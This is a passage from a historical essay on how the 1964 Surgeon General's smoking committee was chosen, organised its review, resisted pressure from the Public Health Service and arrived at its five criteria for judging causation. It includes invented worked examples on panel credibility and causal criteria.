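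A defender of the rule can reply that few people are like Graham. A scientist who has published a conclusion has a reputation to protect, and readers cannot easily tell whether he would give up that conclusion. That is a sound reason for caution, but excluding him also hurts the committee's credibility. Some members of the public wrote to Terry that leaving out the known experts did not bode well for the committee's competence.

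At the first meeting Hundley, the assistant surgeon general, told the members that for almost any other study the Public Health Service would have picked people who knew the topic. These ten were highly qualified but had not concentrated on tobacco. Shopland recalled that they suddenly had about 7,000 studies to sift through and spent their first two meetings working out what to do.

Terry had hoped for a report in six months, but the committee took thirteen. The rule against scientists with public positions explains only part of the delay. The members had full-time university posts and worked on the study at night and on weekends, and they had to cover far more than lung cancer. Experts on smoking would also have needed extra time for many of the other topics.

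The clearest sign of trouble was the cancer chapter, which was in disarray by late summer 1963. Schuman, an epidemiologist, took 30 days off from his university to rework it and give more weight to the epidemiology. His training let him do this even though he was new to the controversy. This suggests that a panel can manage without specialists in the exact question if enough of its members have the right general training. The committee barely had enough, with only one professor of epidemiology.

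One advantage of the members' inexperience was that they had more reason to start from the beginning than Hammond or Lilienfeld would have had, having already done much of the work. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the Service kept encouraging the members to rely on expert opinion, and that they refused because they thought their charge required them to evaluate the data personally.

### A worked example

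Some invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between a panel's credibility and its competence. Suppose a reader gives even odds that smoking causes lung cancer. He can't judge the studies himself, so he relies on a panel's verdict. He asks how often such a panel would blame smoking if smoking does cause lung cancer, and how often it would if smoking doesn't.

The reader suspects that scientists who have already blamed cigarettes would do so again almost regardless of the facts. He puts the probability that a panel of them says "causes" at 0.95 if smoking is a cause and at 0.70 if it isn't. Across 200 such questions, with a real cause in 100 of them, the panel would say "causes" in 95 of the real cases and 70 of the others, or 165 times in all. It would be right in 95 of those 165, so its verdict raises the reader's confidence that smoking is a cause from 50 percent to only about 58 percent.

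For competent newcomers, he puts the probabilities at 0.80 and 0.10. They say "causes" 90 times and are right 80 times, so their verdict makes him about 89 percent confident. If the newcomers know too little to tell good studies from bad, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.30. They still say "causes" 90 times but are right only 60 times, so their verdict makes him only 67 percent confident.

The table adds the reader's belief after the opposite verdict, and a second reader who trusts the experts.

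| Panel, as the reader sees it | Says "causes" if true | Says "causes" if false | Belief after "causes" | Belief after "does not cause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed experts, distrusted | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
| Competent newcomers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| Poorly informed newcomers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 36% |
| Committed experts, trusted | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

How much a group persuades the distrustful reader depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The newcomers are less likely than the experts to recognise a real cause, but he finds them much more convincing because he thinks they would seldom blame smoking wrongly. Even the poorly informed newcomers persuade him more than the experts do.

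Choosing newcomers makes a finding against cigarettes more convincing but also less likely. If smoking does cause lung cancer, the experts fail to say so 5 times in 100, the competent newcomers 20 times and the poorly informed ones 40 times. Choosing newcomers makes sense only if they miss few more real effects than experts would, which is why it mattered so much that Hamill chose able people.

The result also depends on the reader. For someone who trusts the experts, replacing them with competent newcomers lowers the value of the verdict from 95 to 89 percent. The 0.70 represents a sceptic's suspicion, and nobody had shown that Hammond or Wynder would have blamed cigarettes 70 times in 100 if cigarettes were harmless. Terry accommodated this suspicion whether or not it was fair, which made sense if his main audience was the doctors and officials who had doubted Burney, but much less sense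 for readers who already believed Burney.

The calculation assumes that the reader learns only the verdict, but a reader who can follow a report's reasoning has less need to guess at its authors' motives. It also starts him at 50 percent, as if he had heard nothing before. But he could have read the experts' conclusions in 1957 and 1959, and hearing them again from the same people would have told him almost nothing new. A fresh panel could tell him more, though less than a fully independent one would have, because its members were reading the studies that the excluded scientists had written.

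## How the committee organised its review and kept control of it

The full committee met only nine times between November 1962 and December 1963. An even split of the roughly 7,000 studies would have given each of the ten members about 700 to read, or more than 50 a month, and most of them also had university jobs. So they divided up the subject, had consultants do much of the first reading, and used the meetings to argue over the results. They also had to stop the Public Health Service from cutting the work short.

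Most of the evidence for this section comes from LeMaistre and colleagues, who draw on the committee's minutes and on Hamill's papers and letters. They write as participants and take the members' side in their disputes with the Service.

### Dividing up the work

The members arrived at their first meeting, on 9 November 1962, without a plan. Several of them drew one up that evening at the Dodge House, where they were staying, and Burdette presented it the next morning. After some changes, each major subject had someone responsible for it:

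- Burdette took lung cancer, LeMaistre the other lung diseases, Hickam the heart and blood vessels, and Schuman the remaining diseases.
- Cochran took the effect of smoking on death rates overall.
- Fieser took tobacco and its smoke, and Seevers the smoking habit.
- Farber and Furth shared the changes that smoking produces in lung tissue.

Each man could work alone, form a subcommittee or use consultants. Burdette also suggested a small steering committee, but the members never set one up, so Hamill and the subcommittee heads had to coordinate everything.

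From January 1963 the committee worked in the new National Library of Medicine in Bethesda, Maryland. Its staff had their headquarters behind temporary partitions on an underground floor, beside the book stacks. Shopland, then eighteen, started by photocopying articles for the members after hours. For security, the members agreed not to keep records of the committee's deliberations at their own universities.

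They and Hamill chose about 150 consultants. Each needed a security clearance, which usually took one to four months, until Terry arranged for most of them to get one within days of White House approval.

Fieser, for example, used this help for his paper on tobacco smoke. He asked Milton Orchin, a chemist at the University of Cincinnati, to review the literature, and they wrote the paper together. Other specialists then criticised it. Howard Andervont of the National Cancer Institute questioned its statement that only burned tobacco causes cancer, because Wynder had reported inducing cancer in mice with an extract of unburned cigarettes. Arnold Seligman, a surgeon, warned that nobody had proved that certain pure compounds from the smoke cause cancer in people, although they do in mice. The committee discussed the paper and the criticisms in March and accepted the paper.

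Consultants also pointed out where evidence was missing. LeMaistre's subcommittee suspected that smoking caused emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, but doctors could not diagnose it reliably in living patients, and no prospective study had confirmed the diagnosis at autopsy. The consultants proposed a study comparing lungs collected from several hospitals with the patients' smoking histories. The committee liked the idea, but its charge ruled out new research, and the results would have come too late.

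With 7,000 studies to review, the members can hardly have evaluated all the data themselves, as they had aimed to do. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health describes a more modest procedure in *Criteria for Judgment*, Chapter 3 of its 1964 report. Members made some of the primary reviews and consultants made others, but the members insisted on deciding for themselves what the evidence meant.

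### Hundley's shortcuts

Hundley, the committee's vice chairman, ran the meetings once Terry had left the room. He wanted to finish quickly. At the first meeting he suggested working backwards from the single question of whether smoking was a serious enough hazard to require action. If the answer was no, the committee could stop there.

Seevers replied that the word "action" changed the original charge, which was to determine the nature and size of the hazard. He was right, because a committee could agree that smoking called for some action without working out which diseases it caused or how many people it killed. Such a conclusion would have added little to what Burney had said in 1959.

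Hundley also described several ways to run a study, such as hiring a consulting group for the staff work, compiling volumes of data on every subject, or declaring the case already settled. LeMaistre and colleagues treat them as a sign that he did not understand the task. This is a little unfair, because he told the members that he had deliberately picked extreme examples and recommended none of them.

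Hundley's serious proposal was that the committee accept a large reference work, *Tobacco: Experimental and Clinical Studies*, as a fair account of the literature up to 1958 and study only later work in depth. Paul Larson, H. B. Haag and Herbert Silvette had compiled the book with money from the tobacco industry.

Schuman objected to any cut-off date. He said many current studies relied on assumptions from earlier ones "that many of us are not quite ready to accept". If an early study had used a bad comparison group and later researchers had built on its result, a committee that reviewed only work from 1958 onward would repeat the error without noticing it. The members also didn't know the book and wanted some assurance that it was unbiased.

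The Service asked specialists to review the book. LeMaistre and colleagues count eleven reviewers but quote only ten. Lewis Robbins, of the Service's Division of Chronic Diseases, thought the book was slanted in the industry's favour, and several others agreed. Herbert Stokinger, a toxicologist, called it "a masterful review". The overall judgment was that the book was remarkably complete and mostly reported findings accurately, but lacked critical analysis and was biased in favour of tobacco. The committee used it only as a list of references and reviewed the earlier studies as well.

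The reviewers were not neutral either. Nearly all of them worked for the government, mostly for the Public Health Service, which had its own position to defend. One reviewer, Shimkin, had been ruled out as a committee member because of his public position on smoking, but he still reviewed a book that the industry had paid for. Another, Dean Davies, complained that the authors believed there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer, which was the question the committee had to decide.

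The committee's decision was still a good one. Members went back to the original studies instead of replacing the industry's summary with one by the Service, and this protected them from the reviewers' bias as well as the authors'. The committee did not shun the authors, either. Larson agreed to prepare a summary on the effects of nicotine, and the committee thanked both him and Silvette in *Report of the Advisory Committee to the Surgeon General*, the opening pages of the 1964 report.

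### Three levels of judgment

In Chapter 3 of the report, the Advisory Committee described its decisions as judgments at three levels:

1. **Whether a study was valid.** The members considered the investigator's competence and training, freedom from bias, the design and scope of the work, the facilities, and the controls.
2. **Whether the investigator had interpreted the results correctly.** This included the logic of the conclusions and whether the data justified them.
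3. **What the committee itself should conclude.**

Separating the three levels is useful because good data can accompany a bad inference. The committee's treatment of Leiv Kreyberg, a Norwegian pathologist, is an example, though LeMaistre and colleagues do not describe it in those terms.

Kreyberg sorted lung tumours into two groups by cell type. Group I consisted of epidermoid and small-cell anaplastic carcinomas, and Group II of adenocarcinomas and a few rare types. He believed that the rise in lung cancer was almost entirely in Group I tumours and was caused almost entirely by cigarettes. He therefore proposed using the ratio of Group I to Group II tumours in a place to measure how much lung cancer had increased there. For example, if a town had 20 Group II tumours every year and its Group I tumours rose from 20 to 100 a year, the ratio would rise from 1 to 5.

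On 11 and 12 April 1963, Furth, Farber and Hamill met Kreyberg and several American specialists at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology. They set up a row of microscopes with slides of tissue from lung cancer patients in four parts of the United States, and each pathologist examined the slides independently. They all agreed that Kreyberg's classification was reliable, so his work passed at the first level.

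They then compared the tumour types with the patients' smoking and, on this evidence, unanimously rejected the ratio as a measure of the increase in the United States. Kreyberg agreed. His interpretation had failed at the second level, at least for American patients. On 3 May Furth told the full committee that it could not use the ratio for this purpose, but that ordinary diagnoses of lung cancer were reliable enough for statistics. The third-level judgment was therefore to keep the diagnoses and look for another way to measure the increase.

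The members dropped the ratio even though it would have helped the case against cigarettes and the British epidemiologist Richard Doll had accepted the idea behind it. This is some evidence that they were not just collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached.

Before a finding entered the report, a member or consultant reviewed the studies and prepared a statement, a subcommittee evaluated the statement, and the full committee examined the subcommittee's report. The full committee adopted the conclusions after repeated reviews of the draft chapters.

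The first step was the weak point. The Advisory Committee thought it unnecessary to describe its criteria for each level in detail, because all the members had learned scientific standards in their training. Readers can therefore see what the members considered, but not how serious a flaw had to be before they discarded a study. Burdette and Hickam could have applied different standards to cancer and heart disease without noticing. Their colleagues would have caught some of this when they reviewed the drafts, but reviewers are more likely to question the studies in a draft than to ask about those left out.

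### Critics and companies

Hundley suggested a few days of hearings with people such as Hammond, Berkson and representatives of the tobacco industry. The members said it was too early for hearings, and they never held any. They were willing to read submissions from people with committed positions. Schuman worried that scores of scientists like Berkson would otherwise overwhelm the committee.

This saved time, but it meant that critics could not answer the members' objections. Berkson wrote to the committee repeatedly in December 1963, long after the members had decided to spend no more meeting time on him. In one letter he dismissed Hammond's study as "a lot of damned statistical foolishness". Hammond, meanwhile, gave the members unpublished data and ran new analyses at their request. There was a good reason for the difference, since Hammond had data that the committee needed and Berkson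 had mostly arguments that its members had already read, but it meant that for months the committee worked closely with only one side of the dispute.

The Service also asked the tobacco companies for their research. LeMaistre and colleagues list seven responses:

- Liggett & Myers supplied nine volumes through Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that did research for it.
- American Tobacco sent five published papers, on smokers' death rates and on filters.
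- P. Lorillard and Philip Morris each sent one document.
- R. J. Reynolds sent material on the composition of smoke that the committee could already get elsewhere.
- Brown and Williamson sent only a letter.
- The British Tobacco Research Council sent a statement on additives.

The committee thought only the Liggett volumes and the British statement worth a formal discussion. Charles Kensler of Arthur D. Little presented the volumes in person on 3 May 1963, which gave Liggett something close to a private hearing. His data indicated that filters reduced the tar from each cigarette, but that the tar that came through was about as likely to cause skin cancer in mice as tar from unfiltered cigarettes. This was a significant admission for a tobacco company, but the members found little new in the volumes and nothing very useful on human disease.

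They then returned all nine volumes at the firm's request, which made it harder for anyone else to check that judgment. Farber had proposed that the companies list everything they had studied and let the members choose what to see. This depended on full disclosure, which the companies never committed to. The committee asked for more data on smoking and human health, but the companies sent nothing further.

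Fieser, who was responsible for this part of the evidence, surprised the other members in January by mentioning that he had once been a consultant for Arthur D. Little. At the same meeting he told them there was no proof of a correlation between the carcinogens in smoke and lung cancer. There is no sign that his connection to the firm affected his judgment, and he had changed his mind by the end of the year. But readers of the report should have been able to judge this for themselves. The committee thanked Arthur D. Little in the report's acknowledgments without mentioning that one of its members had worked for the firm.

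### The confrontation of May 1963

Terry had told the public to expect a report by the spring or midsummer of 1963, but at each of the committee's first three meetings he promised the members that they could set their own timetable. In March, Hundley estimated that they would probably not approve a final version before the end of the year, and the members adopted the end of the year as a tentative goal.

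The first dispute over control was about who could attend meetings. The Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission, the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce, and the President's science office sent observers to the early meetings to keep their agencies informed. Seevers asked, in front of them, how the committee's deliberations could possibly stay secure. Hundley said he would look for a solution, but in January the observers were still there, and he defended their presence by saying that the agencies had to prepare for Phase II. Schuman saw some value in having them, but most members thought they discouraged free discussion. Hundley finally wrote to the agencies on 2 July to tell them that the meetings were closed.

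On 4 May 1963 the observers did not appear, and Hundley sent out all the staff except Hamill. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, he told the members that they urgently needed to finish and could either let the Service's staff write the report for the committee to approve, or stop their inquiry at once, write up what they had and sign it. He refused to explain the hurry or to say whether Terry had authorised it.

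The suggestion that staff write a draft had some precedent, because the members had already assigned them background papers on less controversial subjects. But much of the analysis did not exist yet. Cochran was still working on the death rates from the large prospective studies, and nobody had written the cancer chapter. A meeting in Toronto on how lung tumours develop was due later that month, and the members would not meet to work out their criteria for causation for another month. A report signed in May would have consisted mostly of the opinions of ten people who were new to the subject.

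The members sent Hundley and Hamill out and talked for about 90 minutes. They called Hundley back, got no further explanation, and sent him out again for another 45 minutes. Bayne-Jones then told him that the Service could not put the members' names on a report unless they had written it and approved every word. He said they would try to finish by the end of the year, but if the Service refused, all ten would resign that day and explain why at a press conference that afternoon. Hundley gave in fairly quickly, and the members let him stay on as vice chairman.

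The threat was credible because of how Terry had chosen the committee. To replace the members, he would have had to repeat the round of nominations and vetoes, and ten resignations over government interference would have seemed to prove the committee's critics right. The members risked much less by leaving, since they had other careers and signing a bad report would have damaged their reputations more than resigning.

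This account is open to question. LeMaistre, Farber and Hamill were all at the meeting, but they were still angry about it when they worked on the book some forty years later. Hamill was also outside the room while the members deliberated. The three men say that the official minutes, which Hundley dictated, do not accurately reflect the closed session. Schuman, who was also at the meeting, wrote in 1981 that the Service had "completely respected" the committee's wish to work in its own way, and he did not mention a deadline.

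The accounts are compatible if Terry kept his promises and Hundley acted without him, as most of the members believed. They thought Hundley was trying to relieve the pressure on Terry. Others suspected Congress or the White House, but nobody has established who wanted the report early or whether Terry knew. There was probably a serious dispute about the timetable that the members won, since the report came out on their schedule. The exact words used and Hundley's motives are much less certain.

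The members had told Hundley that they wanted to keep working with Hamill, but Hamill went on sick leave three months later. By then the members had settled who would decide what the report said. The report lists Guthrie, Hamill's replacement, as staff director and still lists Hamill as medical coordinator.

### Secrecy and release without clearance

The members agreed to release their report directly to the public without letting anyone in the government review or clear it. LeMaistre and colleagues write that they did not ask Terry or the White House to approve the conclusions. This is consistent with Terry's foreword, in which he thanked the committee and promised that the Service would review the report promptly and thoroughly, but did not endorse any of its findings. He officially accepted the report, without changes, more than two weeks after its release.

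This arrangement was risky for the members because they were only advising the Surgeon General. He could reject their findings, and they would then have had to defend them alone. The arrangement also made the report more credible, because nobody could plausibly claim that the Service had written the conclusions to justify its own 1959 statement.

Everyone who attended the meetings had to keep silent about them until the report was released. Secrecy meant that Fieser could change his mind about the evidence without having to retract anything in public, and that the tobacco companies had less to go on if they wanted to prepare a reply in advance. A leak could also have moved the price of tobacco shares. The government was worried enough about this to release the report on a Saturday, when the stock market was closed.

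But because the committee worked in secret, the only outsiders who could catch a mistake before publication were consultants it had picked. Even afterwards, readers could not easily tell who had influenced what, because the committee listed its helpers alphabetically in the acknowledgments, from the American Cancer Society to the Tobacco Institute, and said it could not single out individual contributions. The public also did not learn that the members had threatened to resign, although this would have been a good reason to trust them.

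Most of the reasons for secrecy no longer applied after 11 January 1964. The Service could then have published the minutes, the consultants' papers and the reviews of Larson's book, and asked Liggett & Myers for permission to release its data. The members had already agreed in January 1963 that consultants could publish their own papers once the report was out.

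## How the committee defined "cause" and arrived at five criteria

The members had to agree on what a cause was and how to recognise one before they could decide what to conclude from hundreds of studies linking smoking with a disease. Checking each study's design and its author's reasoning was not enough. They did not have the answers when they began reading. The answers they reached are in Chapter 3 of their report, which is only three pages long.

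### Why Koch's postulates did not fit

Medicine already had a standard for proving a cause. Koch's postulates, named after the bacteriologist Robert Koch, date from the late nineteenth century and set four conditions for blaming a microorganism for a disease:

1. The organism is present in every case of the disease.
2. An investigator can isolate it from a patient and grow it in pure culture.
3. It produces the disease again in a susceptible host.
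4. The investigator can find it in that host afterwards.

Smoking fails the first condition because some people who have never smoked get lung cancer. The second does not apply to cigarette smoke, which is not alive. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but the third condition concerns only susceptible hosts, so a defender of the postulates could say that the healthy smokers were not susceptible. Nobody could check this, because nobody could identify susceptible people in advance. Researchers also could not make people smoke to see whether tumours followed, which ruled out the fourth condition as well.

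According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the tobacco companies for years cited the postulates as proof that smoking did not cause disease. The same reasoning would rule out falls as a cause of broken wrists, since some wrists break in car crashes and most falls break nothing. Alberg, Shopland and Cummings (2014), in *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*, explain that a replacement for the postulates had to allow for a disease having several causes and one agent causing several diseases.

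The members also had a practical reason to want an explicit standard. Shimkin, who had already signed two verdicts against cigarettes, called them the "Flat Earth Committee". He joked that they would examine all the evidence that the world was round and all the evidence that it was flat, then conclude that it was round. If the committee had issued another verdict without better explaining how it got there, he would have been largely right.

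### What the committee meant by "cause"

In Chapter 3, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health kept some of the vocabulary of infectious disease. It called the smoker a "host" and tobacco a "complex agent" that might improve the host's well-being, leave it unchanged or harm it. The members first determined whether smoking was associated with a condition and, if it was, asked whether the association was causal.

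The committee considered three words for a relationship that passed this second test. "Factor" was too weak, because a factor can be a source of variation without being a cause. For example, a town that opens a chest clinic will record more lung cancer, but the clinic doesn't give anyone the disease. A "determinant" was a factor without which the other factors could do nothing. The committee's example was the role hormones can play in breast cancer. It did not explain why it didn't choose this word, but calling smoking a determinant would have overstated its role, since other factors can evidently cause lung cancer in nonsmokers.

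The committee chose the word "cause" because people already used it when discussing smoking and it could convey "a significant, effectual, relationship" between an agent and a disease. The committee added that no member had used the word in an absolute sense. All ten accepted that diseases have multiple causes and result from "many actions and counteractions".

This rules out some meanings of "cause" but doesn't fully explain what the members meant by it. The Surgeon General's *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, the first chapter of a 2004 report on smoking, concluded that the committee could neither define the word precisely nor replace it.

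*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a later model that makes the idea more exact. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the disease, and each condition is a component cause. Smoking and some inherited susceptibility could form one such set, and a different set without smoking could produce the same disease in other people.

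In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people smoke and 1,000 do not. Other causes give the disease to 10 people in each group. Another 90 smokers get it because they have a susceptibility that causes the disease only in people who smoke, so 100 smokers and 10 non-smokers fall ill. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease, but those 90 people would have escaped it if nobody had smoked. Smoking is therefore a cause in the sense used in the Surgeon General's 2004 chapter, which is that some of the cases would not occur, or would occur later, without the exposure.

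The susceptibility is also a cause of those 90 cases, so genes and cigarettes can both help explain them. Under Fisher's constitutional hypothesis, by contrast, inherited make-up produces both the smoking and the cancer, so the same people would fall ill even if they gave up cigarettes.

The committee used "a cause", "a major cause", "a significant cause" and "a causal association" in different conclusions, and wrote that its decision to use these words "affirms their conviction". The 2004 chapter says it is unclear whether words such as "major" and "significant" described the size of the effect, the strength of the evidence, the strength of the claim or some combination of these.

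The size of an effect can mean either how much a cause raises the risk for each person exposed or how many cases it adds across the country. Suppose a disease strikes 1 in 1,000 people. A rare chemical that multiplies the risk by 10 but reaches only 100 people will add about one case. A common habit that multiplies the risk by just 1.5 will add 25 cases among 50,000 people. Either could be called a major cause, the chemical by the first measure and the habit by the second.

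### Why the committee relied on judgment

The committee conceded, almost word for word, a point the tobacco industry often made: "Statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship in an association." A calculation can show that chance would hardly ever produce a tenfold difference between smokers and non-smokers, but it cannot show whether smoking or Fisher's inherited trait explains the difference.

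Unlike the industry, the committee went on to explain how people could still decide whether an association is causal. It called this decision "a matter of judgment" for which a statistical probability is not enough. Population studies could support such a judgment when combined with clinical, pathological and experimental evidence.

*The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* points out that subjective judgment enters every method, because even a formal statistical model of cause and effect requires assumptions. A researcher who adjusts for age and city life, for instance, has to assume that he has not left out something important. A critic who sees the committee's judgment as mere opinion can still fairly ask what it was based on, and the five criteria are a partial answer.

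### The five criteria

Chapter 3 lists five criteria (consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence) without defining them, and refers readers to the section on lung cancer for the fullest account of their use. LeMaistre and colleagues report how the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones explained the criteria in June 1963. The examples below concern an invented glue used in shoe factories and an invented nerve disorder of the hands.

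An association is consistent if different investigators find it at different times and in different circumstances. The glue would meet this criterion if six teams in four countries, some using hospital records and others following workers for years, all found the disorder more common among people who handled it. It would fail if one team found a difference in one factory and five teams elsewhere found none. Consistency makes chance or one researcher's mistake an unlikely explanation, but it is less useful for ruling out an error that every team makes. Fisher complained that the studies of smoking shared such an error.

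Strength is the size of the relative risk. If 30 in 1,000 glue workers develop the disorder each year, against 3 in 1,000 other workers, the ratio is 10 and the association is strong. If the figures are 33 and 30, the ratio is 1.1, and a small difference in age or drinking between the groups could account for it. Alberg and colleagues explain that a hidden factor can account for a large ratio only if it is very strongly associated with the disease. Researchers are more likely to have noticed such a factor.

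Specificity is harder to define. Stallones's explanation refers to cancer at one site, the lung. More generally, an association is specific if the exposure is associated with one disease rather than many, and the disease occurs mainly in people who had that exposure. The glue meets the criterion if its users have numb hands but are otherwise as healthy as other people, and if nearly everyone with the disorder has used it. It fails if users also have more tuberculosis, broken legs and drownings. Because glue doesn't cause drowning, this pattern would suggest that users are poorer than the comparison group or differ from it in some other way.

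The weakness of this criterion is that one agent, especially one as complex as tobacco smoke, can do several kinds of damage. Cornfield and his colleagues had already made this point in 1959, when they wrote that a universe in which each cause had one effect would be easier to understand but "obviously is not the kind we inhabit".

The temporal relationship is right if the exposure comes before the disease. The link between glue and numbness meets this criterion if a doctor found the workers' hands healthy when the factory hired them and the numbness began years later. It fails if stitchers moved to the gluing bench because their fingers were already going numb and the work there was less delicate, since the disorder would then have led to the exposure.

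An association is coherent if a causal explanation fits the other important facts about the disease. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes coherence as a broad category that covered trends in mortality, biological plausibility and dose-response (whether heavier exposure brings more disease). The link between the glue and the disorder would be coherent if the disorder became common a few years after factories started buying the glue, if the people who handled the most glue had the most numbness, and if the glue's solvent damaged nerves in rats. It would be incoherent if the disorder had been just as common before anyone made the glue.

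Coherence covers so much that it amounts to several criteria in one. This makes it the most informative of the five, but also the easiest to apply too loosely, because a determined advocate can usually find a way to reconcile a conflicting fact with his theory.

### Why no criterion was enough alone

The committee wrote that none of the five criteria was "an all-sufficient basis for judgment". Carrying matches, for example, does not cause lung cancer, but it meets three of them. Men who carry matches probably get lung cancer much more often than men who don't, so the association is strong. It is also consistent, because study after study would find it, and correctly ordered in time, because the matches come before the cancer. A researcher would discover that matches are not the cause by looking at coherence, since non-smokers who carry matches to light the stove would have no extra cancer.

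A real cause can also meet some of the criteria only weakly. Suppose that in a second town only 10 smokers have the inherited susceptibility, instead of 90, while other causes still produce 10 cases in each group. Then 20 smokers fall ill against 10 non-smokers, and the ratio is 2 instead of 10. Smoking acts on the body in the same way in both towns, but the association is much weaker in the second. Rothman and Greenland point out that, in general, the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are.

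In 1965, Austin Bradford Hill, a British pioneer of smoking research, set out nine similar viewpoints and warned that none could bring "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause (quoted in De Stavola, 2021, *Life course epidemiology*).

Of the five criteria, only the temporal relationship is necessary, since a cause cannot come after its effect, but Chapter 3 gives it no special status. The chapter sets no weights, minimum ratio or rule for combining the criteria, and it introduces them with the word "include", which leaves room for others.

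This left the members a lot of discretion. Suppose twelve studies all find that an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, but the exposure also doubles the risk of six other diseases. Under Chapter 3, one member could call it a cause because the studies agree, and another could refuse because the association is weak and unspecific. Readers can check what the committee wrote about each criterion, but they cannot work out from the list of criteria how it had to decide. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* had to infer from the verdicts which criteria had counted most.

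Fixed weights would also have had problems. If the committee had required a ratio of at least 3, it would have had to justify choosing 3 over 2 or 4, and the example of the two towns shows that no number is right everywhere. But the members could have stated roughly how much each criterion mattered to them.

### The meeting at Saratoga Springs

Hamill, the committee's medical coordinator, took on the search for criteria and asked Schuman and Cochran to help. He wanted a way to make defensible statements about diseases with many causes. For several months he consulted epidemiologists and read published work on causal inference, without finding a satisfactory answer. He especially valued a 1959 paper by Jacob Yerushalmy and Carroll Palmer on how to investigate the causes of chronic disease.

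The physiologist Ancel Keys had earlier presented a correlation between diet and deaths from heart disease. Yerushalmy criticised it sharply and called for proper handling of bias and confounding. The dispute helped persuade American researchers that they needed guidelines for deciding when an association was causal.

In June 1963 Hamill arranged a three-day retreat at Saratoga Springs, New York. Schuman came, as did Stallones, who taught epidemiology at the University of California, Berkeley, and a medical statistician from the University of Pennsylvania. Cochran had to cancel at the last minute, which left Schuman as the only committee member at the meeting that produced the committee's best-known list.

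LeMaistre and colleagues quote Hamill's account of the last dinner. Stallones took out a packet of Lucky Strikes and wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper: consistency, strength, specificity and coherence. He asked, "isn't this what we've been talking about?" Hamill read the list aloud, and everyone quickly agreed. In the discussion that followed, the others added a fifth criterion, the temporal relationship, which Stallones may have left out because it was too obvious. It is the only one of the five that every cause must meet.

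The group then tried the list on several known causes of chronic diseases, and it worked. This was a weak test, because a list so loose that every association met it would also have passed. The group also needed to try associations that had turned out not to be causal, such as one between a disease and a harmless habit of the people who get it, but there is no mention that it did.

The story of the wrapper depends on Hamill, because LeMaistre and colleagues take it from a letter he wrote in May 2006, almost 43 years after the dinner. The wrapper itself is lost, and Hamill last remembered seeing it in his shirt pocket. He had led the search and considered the result a revolution in epidemiology, so he had reason to remember the evening as a breakthrough. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a search of the committee's records at the National Archives that found nothing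 more about its causal reasoning, and calls the surviving accounts of its deliberations "largely anecdotal". Chapter 3 gives no credit to Stallones, Yerushalmy or anyone else outside the committee.

None of this is a good reason to think Hamill made the story up. He named the people present and gave the credit to Stallones rather than himself. The meeting probably took place much as he described it, though he could easily have misremembered small details such as the exact words and the brand of cigarettes.

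The criteria were probably not new, although LeMaistre and colleagues repeatedly call them that. Scientists had argued throughout the 1950s about what it would take to show that smoking causes lung cancer, and *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* traces the committee's criteria to those debates. Cornfield and his co-authors had explicitly cited the "consistency" of the evidence in 1959. Stallones contributed by reducing a long argument to four short phrases that a committee could adopt.

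The full committee later debated the list at length and adopted it unanimously. Schuman and Cochran, the two members Hamill had recruited for the search, were both heavy smokers, according to Alberg and colleagues. Neither therefore had an obvious personal reason to make it easy to conclude that smoking causes disease.

### Whether the criteria came before the evidence

Later writers often praise the committee for setting its criteria in advance. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* calls them "pre-stated", and Alberg and colleagues write that the committee decided on them before the evidence review. If that were right, the members would have committed to a standard before they knew whether the evidence on smoking would meet it.

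The committee had begun examining the evidence before its retreat at Saratoga Springs. It first met in November 1962, seven months before the retreat, and by June it had accepted a paper on the chemistry of tobacco smoke, checked Kreyberg's classification of lung tumours and discussed Liggett & Myers's research. On 26 May a subcommittee spent a day in Toronto with specialists on how lung cancer develops. According to Chapter 3, the debates about the meaning of "cause" usually came after the members had studied the data, while they were examining their conclusions and how to word them.

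Shopland co-wrote both the article that places the criteria before the evidence review and the book that dates them to June 1963. The two accounts are compatible if "evidence review" means the final weighing and writing, most of which took place after June. The members had the criteria before Schuman reworked the cancer chapter in August and September, and before Hammond sent further results in late September from his new study of more than a million people. But Hammond had already given them a report on the study's first 22 months in May. The members therefore had the criteria before they wrote their verdict, but after they had become familiar with the evidence.

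This weakens the criteria as a test, because people who already know the evidence can choose standards that it meets, even without intending to. At Toronto, Burdette had asked why smoking produced lung cancer easily in people but only with great difficulty in animals. A few weeks later, the group at Saratoga Springs wrote a list with no separate requirement that smoke cause the disease in animals. Animal experiments counted only as part of coherence, where other evidence could outweigh them. This choice had good scientific grounds, because species differ, but someone who wanted to conclude that smoking causes lung cancer would have made it too.

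The problem remains even though scientists had proposed the criteria in the 1950s, because those scientists were mostly arguing about smoking and lung cancer too.

On the other hand, a group choosing its criteria to support its verdict would have had little reason to keep specificity. Smokers were already known to die more often from many diseases, and Cornfield and his colleagues had explained four years earlier why this was weak evidence against causation. The committee kept the criterion anyway and then had to explain why it did not matter that smoking met it poorly.

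Choosing the criteria earlier would also have constrained the committee less than it seems. The list had no weights or minimum ratio, so almost any verdict on a mixed body of evidence could have been consistent with it. The advantage of the criteria was that the members had to give their reasons under five headings, so a sceptic could dispute what they wrote about strength or coherence, whether they had chosen those headings in 1962 or 1963.

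LeMaistre and Farber both personally believed that cigarettes were a cause of emphysema. Farber considered the criteria met, but LeMaistre did not, and the committee held back from calling cigarettes a cause of the disease.

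## How the death rates from seven large studies were combined

Two of the committee's criteria, consistency and strength, depend on numbers, and the best numbers came from seven prospective studies of men in the United States, Britain and Canada. Alberg and colleagues explain that researchers had started such studies because retrospective studies alone would not settle whether smoking caused lung cancer. A prospective study could also count deaths from every other disease. The first of the seven began in October 1951 and the last in October 1959. The committee knew of no other large prospective studies.

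### The seven studies

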